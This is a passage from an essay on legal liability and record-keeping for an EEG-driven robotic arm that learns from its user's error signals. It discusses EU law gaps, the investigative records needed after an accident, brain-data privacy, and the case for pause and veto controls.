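The AI Act and the liability directive cover the developer at length and the deployer more briefly. Neither covers how a court should treat reactions that trained the machine but that the user could not suppress. The issue would arise if the manufacturer tried to recover money from the woman by arguing that she had taught the arm to hurry.

Responsibility for later changes is also unclear. When the therapist recalibrates the decoder, the same EEG yields different rewards, and the arm may learn to move differently. The directive makes someone who substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer, but a routine recalibration that the manual prescribes probably does not count as a substantial modification, even if it caused the arm's later behavior.

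Curtis mentions a 2022 *Nature* report on patients whose implants lost support when the manufacturers closed down or withdrew. If a developer goes bankrupt while its arms are still learning, there may be nobody left who can correct them. The directive allows member states to compensate victims who have nobody to sue, but does not require them to.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, so it leaves out some of what a learning system does to people. For example, an arm that accustoms its user to narrower gaps than she wanted has caused none of these harms.

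Finally, an injured person could sue in time and find that the logs needed as evidence are gone. A manufacturer's liability generally lasts ten years from the sale, and in exceptional cases 25, according to the *EU product liability directive 101 chart*, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months.

### Records and a usable veto

After the accident, an investigator would want to know whether the woman's reactions, the decoder, the formula or somebody's change of settings had made the arm fast. Each possibility calls for a different record:

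| What the investigator wants to know | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Did she react to the slow movements? | EEG around each movement, with the time |
| Did the decoder read her correctly? | Its output, and a copy of the version in use |
| What made the fast movement pay? | Task reward, α and total reward at each step |
| When did the habit appear? | Dated copies of the policy, and every action |
| Who changed the limits or restarted the learning? | A signed list of changes to the settings |
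| Could anyone have stopped the arm? | Every stop command, and the time until the arm stood still |

It is easy to forget to keep copies of old decoders. The company might, for example, have updated the decoder in March. From the same EEG, the old version might have given p = 0.40 for the slow movement and 0.35 for the fast one. The totals would then have been 0.030 and 0.025, and the arm would have stayed slow. The new version gives 0.6 for the slow movement and 0.3 for the fast one. In that case the update made the arm fast, but without a copy of the old decoder, the woman would seem to have become more impatient.

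With all these records, engineers can also retrain a copy of the arm, changing one thing at a time, to see whether the habit still appears. They might set α to zero, restore the old decoder or add a speed limit. The results will be approximate, because a copy that behaves differently would have provoked reactions that nobody recorded. If setting α to zero and adding a speed limit each prevent the habit, her reactions and the missing limit were both necessary causes, but someone still has to judge which party should have acted differently.

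Ten years of EEG recordings would fit on an ordinary hard disk. Two seconds of EEG from 64 electrodes, at 250 samples per second and two bytes per sample, take up 64 kilobytes. Storing one such recording for each of 1,000 movements a day would take about 234 gigabytes over ten years.

Privacy is a better reason for hesitation. Eurasia Review's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You?* summarises a report by the UN Secretary-General that warns against treating brain signals as direct evidence of thoughts or intentions, especially in court. The kitchen log shows p = 0.3 each time the arm rushed past a visitor, and a lawyer could present that as proof that she approved of the danger, when she had noticed only that her cup was arriving sooner. Deleting the EEG and keeping only the decoder's output would protect her less than it seems, because she could no longer show that the decoder had misread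 her. It would be better to encrypt the recordings so that opening them requires two keys, give her one of the keys, and let a court order access only for the period around an injury.

Records help after an injury, but to prevent one, the people responsible also need the power to intervene. The deployer must be able to pause learning on every arm at once and restore last month's policy, and the therapist should be able to do the same for the arm she is working with. Kellmeyer and colleagues suggest letting a paralysed patient authorise what a spelling system has written before it counts as hers. Approving every movement of an arm would be exhausting, so the equivalent for an arm is letting the patient veto movements.

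Her failure to use the veto counts against her only if the veto is a deliberate command sent by a route that doesn't depend on the ErrP decoder, the arm moves slowly enough near people for the command to arrive in time, and she knows what to watch for. Even then, she can't watch her cup and her visitors at once, so the arm should have a second stop button within the neighbour's reach.
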